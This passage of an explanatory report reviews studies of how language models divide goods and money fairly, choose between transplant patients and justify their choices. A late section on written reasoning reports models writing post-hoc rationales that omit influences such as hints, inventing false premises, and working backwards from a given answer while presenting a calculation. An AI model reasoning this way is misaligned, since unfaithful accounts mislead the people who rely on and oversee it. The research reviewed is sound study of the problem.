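The other modified problem gave a similar result. In the original, Claude's usual answer (77%) was worth 47, 48 and 43 to the three people, and nobody envied anyone else. With the new values, Claude proposed the same allocation in 86% of its answers, though it was now worth 60, 75 and 35. Hosseini and Khanna still label this allocation envy-free, but by the paper's figures Person 3 values Person 2's good at 45 and their own goods at only 35. The only envy-free option in the new version is to throw everything away. Another allocation, worth 50 to each person, satisfied both equitability and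 maximin, and Claude proposed it in 6% of its answers.

In one of the ten problems, the models rarely used money to even out an unequal allocation. The obvious allocation of the three goods is worth 45, 40 and 45, and there are five units of money to distribute. Giving all five to Person 2 leaves everyone with 45, and 55% of people did this. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did.

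Hosseini and Khanna then wrote simpler problems with two people, two goods and 50 units of money. In one, both people value the first good at 60 and the second at 40. Giving 15 units to the person who gets the first good and 35 to the other leaves both with 75. Every model except GPT-4o split the money evenly instead, which leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65. An even split is a very familiar fairness rule, but here it preserves the 20-unit gap between the goods. This result is what we would expect if models imitate norms, applying a familiar rule even where it fits badly.

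The answers also changed with details that are irrelevant under any fairness principle. As a bystander in the problem described earlier, Claude most often gave one person goods worth 60. When Claude took that person's place in a nearly identical problem, it kept only 40 in 88% of answers. It threw away a good worth 20 to itself and at most 4 to anyone else, which looks more like politeness than fairness.

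The order in which the goods were listed also affected the allocation. When the prompt fixed the answer format, Gemini allocated six goods the same way in 99 of 100 answers. After the researchers listed the goods in a different order, it gave that allocation only 7 times.

### When models choose from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna also asked the models to choose the fairest allocation from a menu instead of constructing one. Each menu had four or five options, mostly the ones that people had proposed most often. GPT-4o chose the equal option in more than 60% of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude chose it in more than 70% of its answers to four of them. In the problem where the two models had almost never proposed 45 each, both chose it more than 80% of the time, although the menu also contained the allocation worth 48, 60 and 52. Gemini and Llama chose the equal option in less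 than 2% of their answers.

GPT-4o and Claude's failure to propose equal allocations does not show that they lack a preference for equality, because they may have been unable to find such allocations. In the problem with three people and four goods, any of which may go to waste, only one of the 256 possible allocations gives everyone the same value above zero, whereas giving each good to the person who values it most requires no search.

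Another test supports this explanation. The researchers told the models which criterion to satisfy. The table gives the success rates for the three goods in the worked example.

| Model | Perfect equality | Envy-freeness | Maximin | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 52% | 71% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 5% | 87% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 7% | 40% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 1% | 31% | 99% |

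All four models could maximise a total, but none could reliably equalise, even when told to. When told to equalise in the problem with six goods, GPT-4o succeeded in 3% of its answers. The models may have struggled in the worked example partly because they avoided throwing a good away, which both equality and envy-freeness require there. But they did throw goods away in other problems.

Weak computation is only part of the explanation. If a model favored equal outcomes but could not find them, its answers should at least come close. In the modified problem, where all three people could have received 50, GPT-4o's most common answer was 60, 75 and 35, a gap of 40 between the best-off and the worst-off. It chose an allocation with a gap of 15 much less often.

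The menu result can also be explained without a principle. A model may pick 45, 45 and 45 from a list only because it has learned to prefer matching numbers. However, when no option was equal, GPT-4o and Claude tended to choose the one with the smallest gap. With gaps of 20, 23, 28, 32 and 72 on offer, GPT-4o chose the smallest in 89% of its answers and Claude in 73%. Gemini and Llama mostly chose the option with the largest gap, which also had the highest total.

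The models' preferences were not very firm. When the researchers added explanations of the criteria each option satisfied, every model's most common choice changed in several problems. Llama, which had almost never picked the equal option, picked it most often in four of the five problems. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that words such as "equitable" and "maximin" attracted the models, as norm imitation would predict.

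### What makes a problem unfamiliar

A problem is out-of-distribution for a model if it is unlike the problems in the model's training data, so no stored answer fits it. Researchers can rarely confirm this directly, because most developers do not publish their training data. Herreiner and Puppe's ten problems certainly can't be assumed to be out-of-distribution, because both the problems and the human answers were in print long before anyone trained these models.

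If a computer randomly draws one person's values for ten goods from the whole numbers 1 to 50, there are about 98 quadrillion possible lists, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the one it gets. But the kind of problem may still be familiar. Fair division is an academic field with textbooks, and a model could have learned the definition of envy-freeness and several methods for achieving it from them.

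That kind of familiarity doesn't undermine the test, because a model that has learned a method still has to apply it to the new numbers. The greater danger is that a shortcut happens to give a good answer. Giving each of the six goods to the person who values it most produces the allocation that Gemini gave 99 times. In that problem, the same allocation also satisfies envy-freeness and maximin, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model had applied either principle.

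A practical standard for novelty is that the obvious shortcuts should fail. These include splitting evenly, giving everyone one item, giving everyone a favourite and giving each good to the highest bidder. Researchers can check without the training data whether each shortcut breaks the criterion they are testing for.

### Thousands of random problems

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of allocation problems, mostly random. These had two to ten people and up to five goods per person, and every good had to go to someone.

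Because envy-freeness is often impossible under that rule, their main measure of fairness is a weaker criterion, envy-freeness up to one good. A person may prefer someone else's bundle, but only if removing one good from that bundle would end the preference. An allocation scores 1 if it meets the criterion and less otherwise. For example, if someone values their own bundle at 20 and another person's bundle, without its best good, at 50, the score is at most 0.4.

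The maximum Nash welfare algorithm always scores 1. For each allocation, it multiplies the values that people place on their own bundles, then it picks the allocation with the largest product. In the three-good example, it picks the allocation worth 80 and 40, because 80 × 40 = 3,200, while the maximin allocation gives 45 × 65 = 2,925.

| | Average fairness score | Share of the highest possible total |
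|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash welfare | 1.00 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 94% |

Cookson and colleagues conclude that models asked to be fair put total welfare first. As they increased the differences between people's total values, the models' fairness scores fell quickly while total welfare stayed high. With 15 goods, for example, one person's values might add up to 450 and another's to 1,050. Maximizing total welfare then requires giving most goods to the second person. These differences do not affect whether an allocation is envy-free, because doubling all of someone's numbers does not change which bundle that person prefers.

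The models also did worse at fairness as the number of people grew. With five people and five goods, they were more likely to give everyone one item, even when that was inefficient. With ten goods for the same number of people, their fairness score dropped steeply. "One each" is a familiar rule, but it doesn't settle how to divide ten items among five people with different tastes.

The models should have been able to use an easier method, round-robin, in which people take turns picking their favourite of the remaining goods. This always achieves envy-freeness up to one good. In the three-good example, it yields the utilitarian allocation if Person 1 picks first and the maximin allocation if Person 2 does. In *Don’t Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the study with different random problems, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah compared the models with round-robin. Claude achieved higher totals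 than round-robin but less fairness, while GPT-4o and Gemini did worse on both. The models did worse as the number of people grew from two to eight.

The researchers didn't let the models write out any reasoning in either version of the study, and they left out OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, because of its cost. Few people could divide 15 objects fairly among five others without making notes. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model could do if it were allowed to reason in writing.

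The researchers also varied the one-line story they gave the models, describing the goods and recipients as heirlooms and siblings or as machines and teams. This made little difference, whereas Cook and colleagues found large effects when they disguised the dictator game. A model applying a principle would ignore the story because it adds no relevant fact, but so would a model that merely gives each good to the highest bidder.

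Naming the criterion and defining it mathematically made all three models somewhat fairer in the 2026 version. In the earlier version, it had helped only GPT-4o. Even when it helped, fairness scores fell as people's values became more uneven.

The most informative prompt stated the same mathematical condition as a puzzle, without mentioning fairness or allocating goods. With this prompt, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini no longer fell as values became more uneven, though Claude's still did. The puzzle required the same amount of computation, so the original wording must have caused part of the problem for GPT-4o and Gemini. Mentioning fairness and goods seems to have introduced other ideas about what makes a good allocation, such as giving things to those who value them most.

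Asking for a fair allocation moves models away from maximising the total, but not far enough to satisfy a strict criterion. All of the models Hosseini and Khanna tested chose the highest total less often when asked for a fair allocation than when asked for "an allocation", the "most desirable" one or one "acceptable by all".

Cookson and colleagues also used 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that divided goods for its users. The models' allocations were noticeably fairer on these than on comparable random problems. About 95% of the Spliddit problems involved only two or three people, which may be part of the reason.

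### Two patients and one kidney

In all these problems, the prompt supplies the values and the model only has to combine them. Many real allocations also require a judgement about which facts matter. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney, and compared the models' choices with those people made in earlier studies.

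In one experiment, the patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission), which gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The 289 human participants generally favoured younger patients, but they could prefer an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. DeepSeek V3 and R1 preferred the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the lighter drinker regardless of age or health.

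A rule such as "the younger patient first" meets the definition of principled reasoning, but it is cruder than most people would accept, because it puts any difference in age above any difference in health. Consistency on new cases is therefore evidence that a model has a rule, but not that it has weighed the considerations.

When one transplant patient was better off on every count and over 90% of people made the same choice, the models agreed with them. In cases designed to divide people, most models often chose the patient whom the majority had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to time spent on the waiting list. They also tended not to let a patient's dependent children outweigh a record of serious crimes.

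In another experiment, the models could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used this option in all kinds of cases, but the models rarely did. Rewording it as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. A model that had weighed competing considerations would presumably find some cases evenly balanced, as people do.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four small models to imitate 3,960 human decisions about patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The best of the four, Qwen3-14B, went from predicting 58% of new decisions correctly to 77%. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients' details, reached 78%. When they could also flip a coin, the trained models learned to do so, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, so they had learned how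 often people hesitate but not in which cases. A model can evidently match human decisions quite well without anything like moral reasoning.

### Newer models as one of four pirates

Most of the models above are several generations old, and newer reasoning models might no longer make the same arithmetic errors. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, along with smaller models, on random problems that 150 people had also answered. The task differed from those above because each model played one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure, and had to judge a share it had already received.

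In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the pirate, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together. A quarter of the total is $59, so the share is proportional, meaning it is worth at least an equal fraction of the whole. It may still not be envy-free, because another pirate could have a bundle that this pirate values at $90. The model saw only its own bundle in some versions of the task and everyone's in others. The question was either whether the share was acceptable or whether the pirate wanted to swap with another.

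The reasoning models distinguished between the fairness criteria much more sharply than people did. They almost always accepted envy-free allocations and almost never accepted allocations that met only a weaker standard, such as envy-freeness up to one good. People accepted the weaker ones about half the time. The pattern held when siblings, competitors or refugees replaced the pirates, and Han and colleagues describe the models as acting as though they applied a fixed rule.

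The newest models also responded to facts that should matter under such a rule and largely ignored how the question was framed, which should not matter. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% of shares when it could not see the other bundles and 19% of comparable shares when it could, because seeing them can reveal that someone else has a better bundle. Among people, acceptance rose slightly, from 80% to 86%. When participants were offered a swap instead of being asked whether their share was acceptable, acceptance fell from 73% to 31% among people, but only from 30% to 26% for GPT-5.6-Terra. DeepSeek-R1 was less consistent, and its acceptance rose from 25% to 46%.

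The numbers were random and the answers often differed from people's, so neither recall nor imitation of human choices explains these results well. The results are the best evidence among these studies that a model can apply a demanding criterion to a new case. But judging one's own share is much easier than constructing a fair allocation for everyone, so they do not show that newer models would do better at the task that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed.

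Self-interest could also produce much of the same behaviour. A pirate who envies another's bundle would, by definition, gain from a swap, so a purely selfish player and a strict believer in envy-freeness will often object to the same shares. The models' other choices are also consistent with self-interest. Most models never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense, whereas a substantial fraction of people did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made swaps that benefited only itself more often than people did.

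When the models saw only their own bundles, the only kind of share that most of them consistently accepted was one worth at least half of the treasure. A selfish pirate would be happy with that share, but a pirate who cared about fairness to all four might ask what was left for the other three. To test whether a model takes the other pirates into account, a study would need to offer its pirate shares that it likes and another pirate envies, and ask whether the whole division is fair.

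## Whether the reasons a model gives explain its choices

The reasoning models that played pirates in Han and colleagues' experiment could have rejected the same shares out of self-interest or out of a belief in envy-freeness. An obvious way to find out which is to ask a model for its reasons, and models readily supply them. Anyone who takes those reasons at face value relies on this argument:

1. A model can state a fairness principle that supports the way it divided something.
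2. The reasons a model states are the reasons it made the choice.
3. The model therefore made the choice by applying the principle.

The first step is often true, but the second is doubtful. Models learn from human text both how people divide money and how they justify the division, and they could learn the two separately.

### Three tests of a stated reason

Suppose a model divides the $100 from the earlier example by giving $75 to the worker who did three hours and $25 to the worker who did one, and writes that pay should follow the hours worked. Researchers can test that explanation in three ways.

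The weakest test is whether the model's reason agrees with its choice, as it does in this case. A model that wrote the same sentence and then split the money evenly would fail. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of moral dilemmas with scoring criteria, awards points in one of its dilemmas for explaining how the reasoning justifies the conclusion. A model can earn those points even if it reached the conclusion first and found reasons later.

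A stronger test is to change the fact that the model cited. If the hours explain the division, changing them to four and one should produce an $80/$20 split. If the model passes, this shows that its choice depends on the hours and that its explanation helps predict what it will do. The model could still be copying whatever ratio appears in the prompt, which a test with irrelevant numbers, such as those on the shirts, would reveal.

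The third test leaves the prompt alone and edits the model's written reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the procedure formally. A model receives a question q and writes steps s₁ to sₙ before its answer. A researcher replaces step sₖ with a contradictory step s′ₖ, and the model then writes the remaining steps again and gives a new answer:

a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, sₙ*)

If the new answer differs from the original, the edited step may have influenced it. But a model's answers can also vary between runs without any edit, so researchers have to compare many edited runs with many unedited ones.

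| What the researcher does | Expected result if the explanation is right | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the stated reason with the $75/$25 split | They agree | Whether the model chose first and justified the choice afterwards |
| Changes the hours to four and one | $80/$20 | Whether the model merely copies ratios |
| Changes the written principle to "everyone gets the same" | $50/$50 | Whether the model would follow any text in that position |

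A failure on the third test can be misleading. Suppose the researcher changes "three hours" to "two hours" in the reasoning but leaves "three hours" in the prompt. A model that uses the edited number gives the first worker about $67. A model that rechecks the prompt gives the first worker $75, so it appears to ignore its reasoning when it has corrected a mistake. Edits are more informative when they change something the prompt doesn't specify, such as which principle to apply.

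### What six models offered in the ultimatum game

In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiment, every offer came with a written rationale, so each offer can be compared with the reasons given for it. They tested six models, each playing for itself or advising a user, against a person or another AI, with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In separate prompts, they asked the models for the lowest share a responder should accept.

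| Model | Average offer | Change in offer when the stake grows tenfold | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | No significant change | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |

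Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' behaviour into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts almost anything as responder. In "human mode", it makes fair offers and refuses low ones. In "altruistic mode", it gives away well over half. The same model could switch between modes when the stake or the players changed.

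Llama 3.3's average offer of 44% looks human, but its offers varied widely with its role. At $10, its estimated offer was about 92% when it played for itself against another AI and about 20% when it advised a person who faced an AI. These estimates come from a regression in which each feature of the prompt shifts the offer by a fixed amount. Two other regressions, which let the effect of one feature depend on the others, estimated drops from 102% to 10% and from 92% to 7%. An offer of 102% is impossible, so the exact figures are unreliable, but all three regressions show a drop of more than 70 percentage points.

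The drop may be principled. Since an AI has no obvious use for money, someone who cared about need would advise the person to keep most of it. DeepSeek's offers fit a concern for need quite well in three of the four pairings. The table gives the offers implied by the most detailed regression.

| Decision-maker and other player | $10 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model for itself, facing a person | 50% | 50% |
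| Model advising a person, facing a person | 49% | 46% |
| Model advising a person, facing an AI | 10% | 10% |
| Model for itself, facing an AI | 54% | 6% |

The last row is harder to defend. If two AIs have equal claims to $10, they also have equal claims to $10,000, so a principle of equality cannot explain why the offer falls from 54% to 6%.

### Fairness as a way to get an offer accepted

Araujo and Uhlig report that many models moved away from equal splits when the stake or the opponent changed, but still justified their choices in terms of fairness. This counts against taking their rationales literally. If "fair" means equal, a larger stake should not change the share. If it means something else, the rationale should include the reason the new share is fair.

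In most cases, the reason the models gave for a fair or generous offer was that it was more likely to be accepted, not that fairness was an end in itself. A purely selfish proposer could give the same reason. Mistral, for instance, advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI responder. It called this a "fair proposition", but its stated aim was to make sure that the user got something.

The risk of refusal can justify offering more than the minimum, but it doesn't easily justify offers this large. Mistral's own average threshold for accepting was 47%, so an even split would often have been enough for a responder like itself. Llama 3.3's threshold was much lower when it responded to another AI over $10, between 2% and 24% depending on the regression. Araujo and Uhlig calculated that, if the other AI had the same thresholds, Llama gave up 96% of the most it could have earned as a proposer.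 The risk of refusal could explain those offers only if Llama predicted that other AIs would have much higher thresholds than its own.

Some rationales also contained errors in game theory. A few described the game as "zero-sum", although a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Others cited "tit-for-tat", a strategy of copying the other player's previous move, in a game with only one round. Araujo and Uhlig also criticise models for describing a very generous split as a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. That description can be technically correct, because a proposer does best to offer 90% to a responder who would refuse anything less, but it gives no reason to expect such a responder.

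### Whether the models copied the literature

Araujo and Uhlig also consider a "parrot mode", in which models merely copy responses from the experimental literature. They conclude from the rationales that it plays "little to no role". Yet they warn that a rationale is not reliable evidence that coherent optimisation produced an offer. For the same reason, a rationale that doesn't mention earlier experiments doesn't show that the model wasn't copying them. A model could offer half because it had learned that people usually offer 40–50%, but write only about fairness. Araujo and Uhlig asked the model why it chose its offer, but not whether it knew of similar experiments.

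The offers are better evidence. Simple recall cannot explain an offer of 92%, which matches neither the usual human result nor the textbook solution, so the claim is plausible for the altruistic mode.

It is much less secure for the other two. In most Spock-mode rationales, the model worked backwards from the responder's decision and called the result the subgame-perfect prediction. Both the answer and the term are standard in textbooks. GPT-5 mini may have derived the answer itself, since the derivation takes only two steps, but its rationale would look the same if it had remembered it. Four of the models offered more to people than to AIs, which Araujo and Uhlig suggested might reflect "received wisdom from human experiments".

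The order of the text alone could not show whether the model's reasons explained its offer in the experiment. The answer format required the rationale before the amount, so the reasons could have influenced the offer, but a model can also determine an amount internally and then write a rationale that leads up to it.

### Reasons that agree with a surprising choice

Outside economic games, stated reasons and choices usually agree. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic moral dilemmas. They had other models grade the responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of responses, compared with about 20% among people.

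The grades for reasoning and for action were strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, often used high-stage language while making a choice that the researchers associated with a lower stage. This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because reasons at different stages can lead to the same action. For example, a person might refuse to steal a drug because they fear prison or because they respect everyone's rights.

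*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) studies a choice closer to the allocation problems in this report. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B has drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. The study tested 12 models, seven of them with reasoning both on and off, making 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of the story in ten separate sessions.

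The models largely agreed with people about who was to blame. In a related set of stories, people rated Patient B's responsibility for the harmful habit 4.42 out of 5 on average, and models rated it 4.43. But when they had to allocate the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, while models chose Patient A in 9.4% of answers with reasoning on and in 24.7% of the other answers. Most models preferred to decide at random.

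On average, the models' reasons agreed with their choices, even though the choices were unlike most people's. The models also rated the unfairness of deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 among people. Someone can consistently believe that a patient is to blame and that blame should not determine who gets a kidney.

Hosseini and colleagues also changed relevant facts. When Patient B had no easy way of knowing about the risk, models chose Patient A in 7.5% of trials, down from 24.2% when Patient B had known. That change is sensible for a model that takes blame into account, but it is less informative about a model that always chooses at random on the grounds that blame should not count.

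A better test for such a model is to give it a reason other than blame to favor one patient. In a third medical setting, hip replacement, smoking did not cause the disease but made recovery from surgery harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off had chosen at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but it gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85% of trials. This fits a principle of ignoring past conduct but considering future medical benefit. Few other models changed in this way, and the increase in the average share for Patient A, from 16% for kidneys to 23% for hips, was not statistically significant.

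The researchers then examined written reasoning from five configurations. OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning, so its two models supplied a visible explanation instead. In 279 trials, the model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these, it acknowledged the responsibility and gave a fairness reason for setting it aside. Hosseini and colleagues see this as a principled refusal that reflects a stable commitment.

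That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers sorted the explanations mainly by keywords, and they acknowledge that some of their fairness categories would fit almost any decision to choose at random. The choice was also less stable than they suggest. When they asked each question in a new conversation, the share of decisions to choose at random fell from 83% to 64%, although splitting the questions across conversations doesn't change what is fair.

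### Whether there is a stable judgement to explain

If a model's judgement changes with irrelevant details, a principle cannot fully explain its choice, however well the model argues for it. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions between a model's answers to versions of the same dilemma. They wrote four scenarios, approached each from three schools of ethics (based on duties, consequences and character), and phrased each approach in three ways. Three small models answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 answers.

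The researchers translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Google's Gemini and human annotators, and checked every pair of answers from the same model, scenario and school. Their headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from a single scenario about lying to a mother with dementia, under a single school, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across the whole study, the tables imply 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. In the fairness scenario, about dividing a library budget between large and small branches, only one of 27 pairs conflicted.

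Even these figures may be too high. Under the consequence-based approach, one library prompt included the claim that funding small branches would do the most good, while another included the claim that splitting funding evenly would reduce total library use. A model that bases its choices on consequences should respond differently to those claims. In the dementia scenario, one published conflict is between an answer that morality depends on motives and consequences and one that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues say that the underlying statements "do not completely align", which is a much weaker claim than that they contradict each other.

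Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used a more precise test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* A model that weighs values should be able to rank them, and a ranking has to be transitive. If a model judges an act of favouritism worse than an act of disloyalty, and the disloyalty worse than an act of disrespect, it should also judge the favouritism worse than the disrespect. Otherwise its judgements form a cycle that no set of weights can reproduce.

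The researchers presented pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of one of seven values, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. The model had to choose the worse violation. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of values at six levels of severity and in both orders. With reasoning switched off, each of five models assigned probabilities to "1" and "2" as its first token. The researchers read these probabilities directly, so they did not need repeated trials.

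They then applied three standards to the 60 resulting sets of choices:

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| A single ranking | In every pair, the model favours the higher-ranked violation at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| A firm ranking | It does so at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from switching between several consistent rankings | 13 of 60 |

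A model can pass the third standard and fail the first, or the reverse. Suppose it judges x worse than y with a probability of 0.6, y worse than z with a probability of 0.6, and x worse than z with a probability of only 0.4. These choices fail the first standard because they form a circle, but they pass the third because a model could produce them by switching between rankings. If the first two probabilities were 1 and the last were 0.5, the choices would pass the first standard and fail the third. Any ranking with x worse than y and y worse than z also has x worse than z, so switching between such rankings would keep the last probability at 1.

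Wasson and colleagues stress how weak and unstable the rankings were, but 36 consistent rankings out of 60 is far above chance. A model that decided each of the 21 pairs by tossing a coin would produce a consistent ranking only about 0.24% of the time. The models' choices clearly had some structure, which may partly reflect the stories, because human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty at every level.

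Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, physical harm fell from the worst violation to second from last in Grok's ranking. A stated reason such as "physical harm is worse than favouritism" cannot fully explain a choice that depends on which story came first.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical care first, fairness fourth and loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the combined ranking matched none of the individual sets. An average over many prompts can therefore suggest a principle that the model did not follow in any of them.

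### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Computer scientists call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. They often test this by adding a suggested answer to a question, then checking whether the model switches to it and whether the reasoning mentions the suggestion. A comparable test for fairness would be to tell the model that most people split the money evenly. If the model then switched to an even split but wrote only about equal respect, its reasoning would have left out an influence on its choice.

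Models' explanations often omit things that influenced their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which models usually chose a suggested answer and justified it, but almost never mentioned that the suggestion had influenced them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. That study tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which developers have since replaced.

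Researchers can sometimes see inside a model that its stated reasoning differs from how it reached its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which it invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes an example in which the model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but internally it had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce that answer.

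*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could often read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They then altered that activity to push the model towards a different answer. When this led to a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it, and sometimes wrote premises that did not support it. A model given a fairness problem could likewise settle on an equal split immediately and then write a paragraph about equal claims.

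*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that a model reaches its decision by writing its rationale. The paper analyses repeated games in which models from Google and OpenAI wrote a rationale before choosing whether to cooperate. It cites this order as evidence, along with correlations between the rationales and the choices. For example, in some games the models cooperated less when their rationales discussed the opponent's likely behaviour.

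As with Araujo and Uhlig's answer format, the order of the text shows only that a rationale can affect the choice. We would also expect the correlations if an earlier internal decision shaped both the rationale and the move. We could separate these possibilities by editing the rationale, rather than just reading it, and seeing whether the move changes.

Both views may be right about different tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and other evidence that models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed. Splitting $10 with a stranger takes almost no reasoning, so a model's rationale for an even split is especially likely to have played no part in the choice. Dividing six goods among three people who value them differently takes many comparisons, and a model that writes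 them out is more likely to depend on them.

The order in which a model decides and reasons can also affect its moral choices. *OMIT the Action* (2026) compared ways of prompting models that tend to favour doing nothing in difficult dilemmas. Some prompts that involved reasoning strengthened this tendency. The paper suggests that a model which first answers in favour of inaction may use its later reasoning to rationalise that answer. Prompting the model to state a relevant moral principle in one sentence before applying it did not strengthen the tendency. But stating a principle was not enough by itself to prevent inaction, since some answers that included principles still favoured it.

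A useful explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do when the facts change. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this with unusual behaviours and mistakes by two Qwen models. A second model read a transcript and predicted the first model's behaviour on altered prompts, with or without the first model's explanation. The explanations helped none of the five models used as predictors, which ranged up to Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. None of these behaviours involved dividing money, and explanations that cite something as simple as hours worked may be more useful.

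### People also justify choices afterwards

One objection is that people would fail many of these tests too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

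In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually make moral judgements, too, by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. He used a story about adult siblings who have sex once, in secret and with contraception. Many people condemn the siblings by citing harms that the story rules out, and still condemn them after running out of arguments.

In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a questionnaire on moral issues and secretly reversed some of the statements after they had answered. When asked to explain their views, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own. Many argued for the opposite of their original position.

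People often explain their moral judgments inaccurately, but this doesn't prove that they aren't reasoning. A model's inaccurate explanations therefore can't establish that it is merely imitating fairness. The human evidence also shows that people can cite a principle they didn't apply, so we can't safely infer that a model applies a principle just because it cites one.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's reasons sound convincing because people often have no direct access to what influenced them, and instead rely on shared ideas about what usually causes such choices. An outside observer could guess the same reasons. A model trained on millions of human explanations could also be very good at guessing them, and its account of an even split would sound reasonable whether or not it was true.

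A fair requirement is that a model's choices follow its stated reasons when the facts change. Requiring a complete and accurate history of its decision would be unreasonable, since people cannot give one either. We often judge people by whether they act on their stated reasons. A manager who says that bonuses depend on sales has to give next year's bonus to whoever has the highest sales that year, whatever the manager was thinking the first time.

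Researchers have less excuse for leaving this requirement untested in models than in people. A person remembers the first version of a question and may try to appear consistent when answering the second. With a model, researchers can present the two versions in separate conversations, repeat the test hundreds of times, and edit the model's written reasons partway through.

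## How post-training and added reasoning change fairness

Researchers can test what causes a model's fair behaviour by editing its written reasons, making it reason more before it answers, comparing versions that developers trained differently, or altering its internal activity while it plays. Each method changes a suspected cause and keeps as much else as possible the same, so it gives better evidence about causes than comparing the model's choices with human ones.

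Someone who doubts that models reason about fairness could use such experiments in this argument:

1. If a model worked out fair choices by reasoning, more reasoning would make its choices fairer, or at least more consistent.
2. Models that reason more share less.
3. Their sharing therefore comes from something other than reasoning.

### Six games with and without reasoning

The main evidence for the second step comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025). Its title comes from a 2012 study in which Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish on reflection, but other researchers still dispute that conclusion.

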